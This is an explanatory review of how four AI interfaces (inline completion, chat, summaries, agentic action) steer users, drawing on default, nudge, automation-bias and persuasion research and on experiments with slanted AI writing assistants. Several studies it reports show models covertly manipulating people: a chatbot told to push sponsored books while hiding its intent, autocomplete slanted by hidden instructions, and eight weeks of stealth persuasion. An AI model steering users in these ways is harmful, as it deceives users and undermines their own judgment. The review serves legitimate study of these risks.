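# How the form of an AI interface affects how much a model steers its users

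## What steering means and how the four interfaces differ

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies build the same model into many products. It finishes sentences in an email editor, answers questions in a chat window, summarises long comment threads and, as an agent, books, buys or sends things for its user. A model's interface is the form in which its output reaches a person. A model may lean, which means that it consistently favours one side of an issue or one option among several. How much a lean influences the model's users depends partly on the interface.

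A school board member might use a model in four ways while her district decides whether to keep standardised testing. The model finishes her sentence as she emails a colleague, answers her question about whether such tests help pupils, and summarises 200 public comments for her to read. After the board votes to keep a test, she has the model pick one and order it. If the model leans towards testing, or towards one publisher's test, it could steer the outcome in a different way each time. Standardised testing was also among the issues in a study of AI autocomplete covered by Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

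### Two worlds

Steering is the difference between a world in which people use the leaning model and a world in which they use a neutral one, with everything else the same:

S = average outcome with the leaning model − average outcome with a neutral model

Nobody can observe the same person in both worlds, so researchers randomly assign many people to one model or the other and compare the group averages. If average support for testing, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 54 in the first group and 50 in the second, S is 4.

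S measures only the effect of being given a particular model. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll escalates, so they end up with very different conversations. Random assignment therefore shows how being given the rude chatbot affects attitudes, but estimating the effect of a rude conversation requires further assumptions. Writing tools raise the same problem. In the experiment Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) report in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, the assistant offered text only after the writer had paused for 750 milliseconds. People who typed without pausing saw few suggestions, but S includes them in the average.

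The neutral world is harder to define. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that every way of handling a political topic, including inaction, takes some position, so developers can only approximate neutrality. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose one approximation in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They consider only answers that can't be made more acceptable to one side without losing approval from the other, and choose the one that both sides approve of equally. In their survey of 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, an answer with a short paragraph for each side met that standard most often, while the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal on average. But approval doesn't measure influence, and an answer that both sides like could still change the views of one side.

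Experiments use different substitutes for an unsteered baseline. Jakesch and colleagues compared an assistant that favoured social media and one that opposed it with no assistant at all. Comparing the two assistants with each other would have added their effects together, so if each moved people by 4 points, the gap would be 8. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments in which the control group read information cards that favoured one option. The difference between groups therefore shows what a conversation adds to one-sided material. Comparing people with their own earlier views doesn't isolate steering either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people change without any manipulation, and often for the better.

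The outcome can be an attitude, a written text or a choice. Jakesch and colleagues recorded the first two separately. Crowd workers labelled the opinion in each sentence that participants wrote, and participants later answered a survey about their own views. These can differ because people may use text they don't believe. The board member might accept and send a sentence in favour of testing because it is convenient, and her colleague would still read it as her opinion. Similarly, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that people may hold a belief more or less strongly after an AI answer without changing their decision.

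*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment on choices with an unusually clear baseline. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of a catalogue as sponsored and let 2,012 e-book readers pick a book. Choosing at random among the displayed books would yield a sponsored one about 20% of the time. When a chatbot was instructed to push sponsored books, 61.2% of participants took one. That is about 41 percentage points above chance, and about 34 points above the 26.8% who took one when the chatbot put the sponsored books first but described them neutrally.

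### Units

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If the share of board members who favour testing rises from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 10% of its starting value. Reports of AI persuasion often give both kinds of number. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a written message from the same model, which made the conversation 41% more persuasive. The message alone must have moved people by about 7 points. These are points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, while the points in the bookshop experiment are shares of people. The two are not interchangeable, because many people can each shift a little on the scale without any of them changing sides.

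Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. This gives a standardised effect, written as d or in "SD". If answers about testing have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. Among people who mostly agree already, with a standard deviation of 10, the same shift would be 0.5 SD. For this reason, *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) warns against comparing standardised measures across populations.

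For a rough sense of scale, the typical published effect in psychology is a correlation of 0.13 to 0.19, and perhaps no more than 0.10 after correcting for publication bias, according to a review cited in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 SD between two groups of equal size.

### Reasons, manipulation and intent

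S counts all influence on a person, including influence through good reasons. If the chat shows the board member a sound study she did not know about, and it persuades her to support testing, that is steering. Most of the literature on manipulation deals with a separate question, whether the influence is wrong. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts and sound reasons, which leaves the person free to weigh them. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) makes the same distinction but acknowledges that it is hard to apply in practice, since many exchanges contain both.

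Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the proposed definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. For example, defining manipulation as hidden influence fits misdirection well but leaves out nagging, which is hard to miss.

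Two points in that debate apply to the school board. First, accurate information can still manipulate through the selection of what to present, so a summary of 200 comments might mislead without containing a false sentence. Second, the fact that some framing is unavoidable does not justify every choice of framing. One test has to come first on the agent's list, but the choice of which one can still be objectionable. The encyclopedia gives the example of a passenger on a packed train who cannot help bumping into people, but is not entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door on purpose.

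Steering also doesn't require anyone to intend it. Jakesch and colleagues use the term "latent persuasion" for the influence of a model that happens to produce some views more often than others, and they stress that the model may be opinionated by accident. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A model may imitate manipulative text in its training data, or training that rewards approval or clicks may favour outputs that exploit people's weaknesses.

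A model that has a lean does not necessarily steer its users either. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary conversations with a model had no detectable effect on people's political choices, while conversations in which the experimenters told the model which side to argue shifted those choices by more than ten percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it changed beliefs or behaviour, so counting suspicious outputs cannot replace measuring the effect on people.

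### The four interfaces

Inline completion puts proposed text at the cursor while a person writes. In the assistant of Jakesch and colleagues, grey text appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and pressing tab accepted the next word. Designs vary in the timing and length of suggestions. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) makes suggestions only on request and caps them at 30 tokens, roughly a sentence. In the communication aid described in *I, Robot?* (2025), nearly every typed word triggered a suggestion of up to 55 words, and most suggestions went unused. Earlier work cited in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) suggests that paragraph-long suggestions sway writers' expressed opinions more than short ones.

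Completion can also change which considerations writers raise. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an assistant that was positive about social media kept suggesting global connections and access to news, while a critical one suggested addiction and bullying. The finished texts shifted toward the topics each assistant suggested. Once a writer accepts a suggestion, the text usually no longer shows where it came from. In the editor used in *Who Owns the Text?*, accepted words turn from grey to black and look like all the others.

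A closely related interface rewrites the user's text. The board member writes her email, and the model "improves" it. She started the exchange and the words go out under her name, but now she has to find the changes instead of deciding on each one as it appears. Writers interviewed for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) saw suggestions as optional but felt that AI that inserted or overwrote text encroached on their ownership. Readers may never learn that a model changed the text. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) found that people did not consider themselves the owners of AI-generated text but still did not name the AI as its author. For that reason, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) looks for distortion in how others perceive the writer and her views.

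In a chat, the board member asks questions and the model answers them. She knows the claims are the model's, and she can ask for the other side if she thinks to. A summary describes other people's views. If she reads in it that most parents want to keep the tests, she will probably take that as a fact about the parents. To check it, she would have to read the comments, and 200 comments at a minute each take three hours and twenty minutes. An agent leaves her with a result. It has ordered a test, and she may never have seen the others it considered.

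| Interface | Who starts the exchange | Who seems to be the author | What the user sees of the alternatives | Effort to refuse | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | Usually the software, when she pauses | The user | One continuation at a time | Very little: she keeps typing | Yes, until she sends the text |
| Rewriting | The user, who submits a draft | The user | Her own draft, if the product keeps it in view | Some: she compares two versions | Yes, if the draft survives |
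| Chat | The user, with a question | The model | What the answer mentions, and more if she asks | Little to ignore it, more to check it | She can reject the answer but has already read it |
| Summary | The user or the product | The people whose texts it condenses | Almost nothing of what it leaves out | A lot: she reads the originals | Yes, while the originals are available |
| Agentic action | The user sets the task, the model chooses the steps | The user, in whose name it acts | Often only the final choice | Little if it asks first, a lot afterwards | Sometimes: a basket yes, a signed order perhaps not |

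These are typical cases, and a design decision can move a product from one cell to another. The chatbot in the bookshop experiment searched and recommended as a shopping agent would, but the participant made the choice, so it falls between chat and agentic action. When the user can accept the model's proposal by doing nothing, people's general tendency to stay with a default also applies.

### Salience and strength

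Salience is how likely a person is to notice that the model is influencing her at that moment. Strength is the size of S. Measurements do not show that steering is consistently weaker when it is more salient, as we would expect if people resisted persuasion whenever they recognised it.

In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot that steered people more was also easier to notice. Salvi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had perceived any bias, and towards which products. With the openly pushy chatbot, 22.3% reported bias and about 80% of the products they named were sponsored, for an overall detection score of 17.9%. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, detection fell to 9.5% and the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. An ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top had the lowest detection (2.9%) and the lowest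 share of sponsored choices (22.4%). Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning to the openly pushy chatbot raised detection to 35.1%, but the drop in sponsored choices, to 55.5%, was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that biased completions shifted users' attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text. Most users noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them. Steering that users rarely notice can therefore have a weak effect or a comparatively strong one, so an experiment has to measure both how often users notice it and how strongly it affects them.

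Salience is the harder of the two to measure. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be wrong about what a system did, and that the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Salvi and colleagues asked which product the chatbot favoured, so the answers could at least be checked.

### Occasions

An interface's total influence depends on how often people use it and how much each use moves them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one chat about testing moves the board member by 3 points and each completion on the subject moves her by 0.05. If she has one such chat in a month and sees 60 such completions, the chat and the completions each move her by a total of 3 points, assuming the effects simply add up.

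Adding up the effects of the completions probably overstates their total. If a tenth of the accumulated shift wears off between one suggestion and the next, the 60 completions leave her only about half a point from where she began, and further ones add almost nothing. Some fading is realistic, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later. *The piranha problem* (2021) gives a more general reason for doubt. If a hundred trivial stimuli could each change a person's walking speed by 13%, as one famous claim about subtle cues would imply, people's pace would rise and fall by a factor of 1.8, even with many of the effects cancelling out. A leaning model always pushes the same way, so large effects per suggestion would add up to an even less believable total.

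*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested repeated persuasion. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 21 points, which is about 11 or 21 times as much, depending on the measure. Repetition fell far short of making up for the weaker effect of each quiet attempt, but the number of attempts depended on how often people raised the subject. A writing assistant that offers text at every pause would have many more opportunities.

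## What research on defaults, nudges and automation predicts

Long before language models, psychologists and economists measured how the presentation of a choice affects what people choose. Their measurements come from donor registers, cafeterias and cockpits, so they are only a rough guide to chatbots. The mechanisms behind these effects are more useful for comparing interfaces, because most apply to some interfaces more than to others.

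### Defaults

A default is what happens if a person does nothing, and the default effect is people's tendency to stay with it. The best-known study, *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003), asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and could decide whether to be organ donors. The share who chose to be donors was 42% when the state's default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when people had to choose without a default. Switching took one mouse click, so effort can hardly explain the gap between the two defaults.

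Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as consenting donors in countries where they had to opt in, compared with between 86% and almost 100% where the law presumed consent. Under presumed consent, "consenting" meant only that a person had not opted out, so the higher figures include everyone who had never thought about it. Collins complains in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* that even the psychologist Daniel Kahneman got this story wrong. Actual donations differed far less. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 under opt-in. Families can still object and hospitals still need the capacity to operate, so the review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) treats presumed consent as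 one factor among many.

The same caution applies to an agent's purchases. If the school board member's agent orders a test and she does not stop it, the order shows which test the agent picked, but not whether she preferred it.

Researchers usually give three explanations for the default effect: switching takes effort, people may read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, and the default can become the reference point, so that giving it up feels like a loss. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, which pools 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 SD, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. The default significantly increased uptake in 46 comparisons, had no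 significant effect in ten, and reduced uptake in two.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each of the three explanations applied to each study's design. Defaults worked better when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo, but effort made no detectable difference, possibly because few of the studies varied it much. Real policies do vary it. Chile, for example, once replaced a box on a form with a notarised statement for people who did not want to be organ donors. A meta-analysis of food research cited in *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* also suggests that effort matters. It found that making healthy food easier to reach worked better than labels or attractive displays.

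Defaults had the strongest effect on consumer purchases, perhaps because people have weaker preferences about what they buy. Defaults also matter when the stakes are high. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites a company where 86% of new employees joined the pension plan when enrolment was the default and 50% when it was not.

A user rejects grey text at the cursor by doing nothing, so the suggestion is not a default. It still has an advantage because accepting it takes one keystroke instead of a dozen, and perhaps because the proposed words seem like the normal ones. A rewriting tool that overwrites the board member's draft does set a default, because her own words return only if she restores them. So does an agent that orders a test unless she objects. Trust should make these defaults stronger. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect when people distrusted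 whoever had set them.

### The dispute over the size of nudges

A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably shifts choices, without removing options or changing incentives much. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and others include reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with neighbours. Many AI suggestions are more like these milder nudges than like defaults, so the typical size of the milder nudges' effects matters here.

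Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 450 effects from over 200 studies in *The effectiveness of nudging*. The average effect was 0.45 SD, later corrected to 0.43, and the effect for defaults was 0.62. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as expected if small studies are published mainly when they find an effect. Mertens and colleagues estimated the average at 0.31 assuming moderate publication bias, and at 0.08 in the corrected version assuming severe bias.

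Two replies argued that the bias was severe. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) fitted many models of publication bias to the same data and gave more weight to those that predicted the data better. This reduced the average effect to 0.04 SD, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. Their title, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, is stronger than their results. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate was 0.12 with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence favoured neither an effect nor its absence. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) obtained averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 with three other corrections. Their title was *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, but the group, which included Daniel Goldstein, a co-author of the organ donation study, named defaults as an exception.

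Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn objected to the averages themselves, corrected or not, in *Meaningless Means #1*, a 2022 post on their blog Data Colada. The largest food effect in the collection, 3.08 SD, came from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. In another study, people ordered fewer vegetarian dishes when the menu listed them in a separate section. The researchers had expected this, but the meta-analysis counted it as a nudge that backfired. Averaging two results like these does not help predict the effect of another nudge.

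A more technical reply, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026), traces the near-zero averages to an assumption about the shape of the true effects. In the data, 91% of the estimates are positive, most of them small, with a long tail of large ones. The correction models assume a symmetrical bell curve. A bell curve centred near zero contains as many negative effects as positive ones, so the models imply that researchers obtained many negative results and never published them. A lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do little and a few do a lot, would fit the data about as well without all those missing studies. Using a method that looks only at positive results, the post estimates an average of 0.37 SD, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This undermines the claim that nudges never work. It is less helpful to someone planning a new nudge, because an average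 that leaves out the failures is bound to be high.

Government trials avoid part of the problem, because the agencies kept a record of every trial they ran. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares 126 trials by two American "nudge units", covering 23 million people, with trials from academic journals. It reports that the average nudge raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In their 2020 working paper of the same title, the median nudge reached 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the government trials. They also estimate there that an academic trial without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published.

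Both averages have been challenged. The three largest academic effects came from a Swedish supermarket where a researcher dressed as an employee told shoppers about organic bananas, and they were measured against the previous week's sales. After the Data Colada bloggers pointed this out in *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos recalculated the academic average without the problematic studies and got 6.4 points. The government average may also be slightly too high. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found that the government results best fit a model in which some backfiring nudges go unreported. They call the evidence suggestive because the trial plans they could check were too vague to confirm this or rule it out.

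Broader reviews have found the same drop. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other measures, and the average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudging whose average effect fell from 0.27 SD to about zero after correction for the larger effects in small studies.

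The government trials are the better starting point for predicting the effect of slight changes in wording in AI interfaces. They mostly tested letters and emails, and 1.4 points is a plausible effect for a message that a person sees once. They provide no evidence about agents, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded the one trial that changed a default. For defaults, the main estimate is still the 27 points found by Jachimowicz and colleagues, but it is probably too high. They checked for publication bias with older methods, which they advised treating with caution when results vary as much as theirs did.

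Defaults also have longer-lasting effects than messages. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, the effect of home energy reports shrinks by 10 to 20% a year once the reports stop, while a default keeps working without repetition. An agent that signs the board member's district up for an annually renewing test has to steer her only once.

### Order and position

People tend to start at the top of a list and stop before the end. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used California's lottery for ballot order to measure the advantage of being listed first. Major-party candidates gained no detectable advantage in general elections. They gained one to three percentage points in primaries, where voters had less to go on because all the candidates belonged to the same party.

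*The Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) and Its Possible Impact on the Outcomes of Elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports much larger effects. Its five experiments involved 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of two candidates, said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates with a mock search engine and then answered again. Everyone could open the same web pages, and only their order differed. Some participants saw pages that favoured one candidate at the top, and the rest saw pages that favoured the other candidate there.

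In a large online experiment with Americans, the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%, enough to take a candidate from 50% support to about 69%. But the Americans were judging an Australian election that most knew very little about. The shift was considerably smaller among Indian voters during their own national election.

Few participants noticed the bias. When the researchers hid it by moving just one page that supported the other candidate up to third place, nobody in that experiment showed any awareness of it, and preferences still shifted. In a follow-up, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), a short alert cut the shift from 39.0% to 22.1% and a more detailed one cut it to 13.8%, but only alternating the two sides in the ranking removed it. In the bookshop experiment of Salvi and colleagues,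 however, a label and a warning barely reduced sponsored choices. One possible reason is that people who distrust a search ranking can scroll down the list, which they can't do in a chat.

Ranking seems to influence choices mainly by changing what people look at. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but among the hotels people clicked on, position made no difference to bookings. If ranking works this way, interfaces that shorten a list should steer users more than those that only sort it. A chat answer may name three tests out of thirty, and an agent may show only the one it ordered. A summary above a page of search results takes the top position, and agents may themselves respond to the order in which a shop lists its products.

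### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss something because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the aid's wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students flew a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, students with the computer caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments showed that it was wrong and the students had learned that the instruments never failed.

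*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found automation bias among experts as well as novices. Neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. People were most often inattentive to automated systems when they were also doing other tasks. In medicine, *Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) found that wrong advice from decision software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

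A summary can lead to errors of omission. If the summary of the 200 public comments leaves out the parents of disabled pupils, the board member can't tell from the page that they are missing. An agent can lead to errors of both omission and commission, since she may not see the tests it didn't choose and may not question the one it did. A chat answer is most like the cockpit computer's recommendations, and she can compare it with what she knows.

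Reliance can also drop sharply. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. A visible error may therefore greatly reduce a model's influence. But users see errors most easily in chat and completion, where the text is in front of them, and least easily in a summary whose sources they have not read.

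### Persuasion knowledge

People learn from childhood how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to persuade them. Friestad and Wright (1994) called this persuasion knowledge in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. Their central idea is that an action changes meaning when a person recognises it as a persuasion tactic. A customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until she realises it is a sales tactic, and then she reconsiders both the compliment and the assistant. This often leads to resistance, but not always. Friestad and Wright describe people who use this knowledge to reach their own goals, and a customer may recognise a sales pitch and still find it informative.

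None of this happens unless people suspect a motive and have attention to spare. In the experiments in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000), people who were busy dealing with a salesperson were less likely to suspect an ulterior motive than people who simply watched, unless the motive was obvious. Format also matters. In *Going Native* (Wojdynski and Evans, 2016), fewer than one in ten people who saw an advertisement styled as a news article recognised it as advertising. Those who did tended to judge it more harshly.

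The model predicts that the board member will resist most in chat, where she can see that someone or something is arguing with her, and least in completion, where she is concentrating on her own sentence. If a summary sounds one-sided, she may attribute the bias to the parents rather than to the summary.

But noticing an influence does not always weaken it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which nudges worked equally well whether or not people knew about them. Their effect depended on whether people already wanted the option. People may keep a default after learning about it because they still find it convenient or sensible, whereas an argument persuades them less once they doubt the motives behind it. So a notice that an AI drafted a text or chose a product could weaken the AI's influence in a chat but do little when the AI acts as an agent.

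### Self-persuasion

Arguing for a position can make a person believe it. *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change* (Janis and King, 1954) describes an experiment in which students took turns giving a short talk in favour of an assigned view while others listened. The speakers generally moved further towards the view than the listeners did.

A famous explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people relieve by changing the beliefs. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a dull task had been enjoyable. Afterwards, students paid $1 rated the task 1.35 on average on a scale from −5 to 5, while those paid $20 rated it −0.05. The $20 students had an obvious reason to lie, so they had less need to believe what they said.

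Later evidence supports the effect of writing more strongly than it supports this explanation. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Students who wrote an essay against their own view became more favourable to the position in it than students who wrote about something neutral. But stressing that the essay was voluntary made no significant difference, although under dissonance theory it should have.

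Self-persuasion seems most likely with inline completion, because the user writes in her own name and may come to believe what she has written. The effect may depend mainly on how much thinking she does. *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Improvised versus Non-Improvised Role-Playing in Producing Opinion Changes* (King and Janis, 1956) found more opinion change among students who improvised a talk than among those who read a prepared script aloud. A user who presses tab to accept a whole sentence is closer to reading a script, while one who builds her own argument around a suggested phrase is closer to improvising. If this comparison holds, short suggestions could change her views more than long ones, even if long ones change more of her text.

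### Deceptive interfaces

The mechanisms described so far can operate by accident, but companies also use them on purpose. Weinmann, Schneider and vom Brocke (2016) introduced the term *Digital Nudging* for using interface elements to guide choices on a screen. A design that works against the user, for instance by hiding the button that cancels a subscription, is called deceptive design or a "dark pattern", a term that the designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) searched about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 instances, such as countdown timers that restart when they reach zero.

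Some of these designs work by adding effort. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) found that consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points when they removed the "reject" button from the first page of a cookie notice, so that refusing took more clicks. The experiment had only 40 participants, but the result supports the view that default studies missed the role of effort because they rarely varied it.

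In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested both strength and salience by offering Americans a dubious identity-protection plan. With a plain choice, 11.3% accepted. Acceptance rose to 25.8% with mild tricks, such as a preselected "accept" and no outright "no" on the first screen, and to 41.9% with a series of further screens that pressed people to reconsider. The aggressive version also made people angry, while the mild one provoked hardly any backlash. As in the bookshop experiment, the more noticeable design steered more people, but the less noticeable one carried less risk for the company.

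### Predictions for the four interfaces

The mechanisms often lead to conflicting predictions, partly because they concern different outcomes. Through the default effect, an agent should strongly influence what the board member ends up with. But self-persuasion gives no reason to expect the agent to change her opinion of standardised tests, since she has neither read nor written an argument. Completion could shift her views while leaving each decision to her. For chat, persuasion knowledge predicts that she will resist the model's influence, while automation bias predicts that she will trust it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether she sees the model as a salesperson or as an instrument.

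| Mechanism | Inline completion | Chat | Summary | Agentic action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effect | Weak: doing nothing rejects the suggestion, though accepting saves typing | Weak, unless she treats a recommendation as the standard choice | Moderate: the summary stands unless she opens the originals | Strong, above all if the agent acts unless she objects |
| Order and position | Strong for wording: she usually sees one continuation | Moderate: she considers the options the answer names first | Strong: points left out get no attention | Strong: she may see only the chosen option |
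| Automation bias | Moderate: she may accept errors while busy writing | Moderate: she may follow wrong advice, but can question it | Strong: she cannot see what is missing | Strong: she may miss both bad choices and better alternatives |
| Persuasion knowledge | Little resistance, since the text looks like help | Most resistance, if she suspects a motive | Little resistance, or suspicion of the people summarised | Little resistance to the choice, even with disclosure |
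| Self-persuasion | Strong if she builds on the suggestion, weak if she only accepts it | Weak, unless she argues the model's side herself | Weak | Weak |
| Deceptive design | Makes accepting easier than dismissing | Hides a sales motive behind friendly advice | Makes the originals hard to reach | Makes cancelling harder than confirming |
| Where predictions conflict | Her authorship favours a change of view, but accepting text takes little thought | Visible persuasion invites resistance, but an apparently neutral machine invites trust | An error would reduce trust, but she is unlikely to find it | A strong effect on the choice, but little reason for a change of view |

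## Experiments with inline completion

Two large studies have directly tested whether a completion tool that favors one side of an issue changes what its users write and believe, and both found that it does. Four researchers worked on both, so the second is not an independent replication, but it covers more topics and fixes several weaknesses of the first.

### The social media experiment

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that either favoured or opposed social media. The researchers produced this slant with hidden instructions alone. They placed one before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). The model still tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other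 side, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of its completions of sentences the writer had begun.

The assistants considerably changed the opinions expressed in the posts, with a standardised effect of about 0.5. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good for society, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience probably explains part of this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But few participants left the writing to the model. On average, they wrote 63% of their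 sentences without its help and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions.

Participants' own views moved less than half as far as their texts. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, an effect of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant moved views by 0.19 SD in the other direction. Because the two assistants had opposite effects, using an assistant can't by itself explain the result.

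Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the model, and 30% of those who disagreed, denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". These figures may understate how many people noticed the model's slant, since a person can find one-sided suggestions reasonable. Only about a third of those who agreed with the model, and a fifth of those who disagreed, said it had inspired or changed their argument.

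### Five more issues

Jakesch and colleagues had deliberately chosen a topic on which few people have entrenched views. They did not ask for participants' views beforehand, because stating a view might have committed people to it. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues addressed both problems in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 participants in total and preregistered both, recording their plans in advance.

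*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests. Some wrote without AI help. Others received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

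People who used the leaning autocomplete ended up with views nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote alone. According to Science News, 1 on the scale meant no, 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant yes, so half a point is an eighth of the scale's range. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the difference would be 0.4 standard deviations, about twice the effect in the social media experiment. The fixed list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete.

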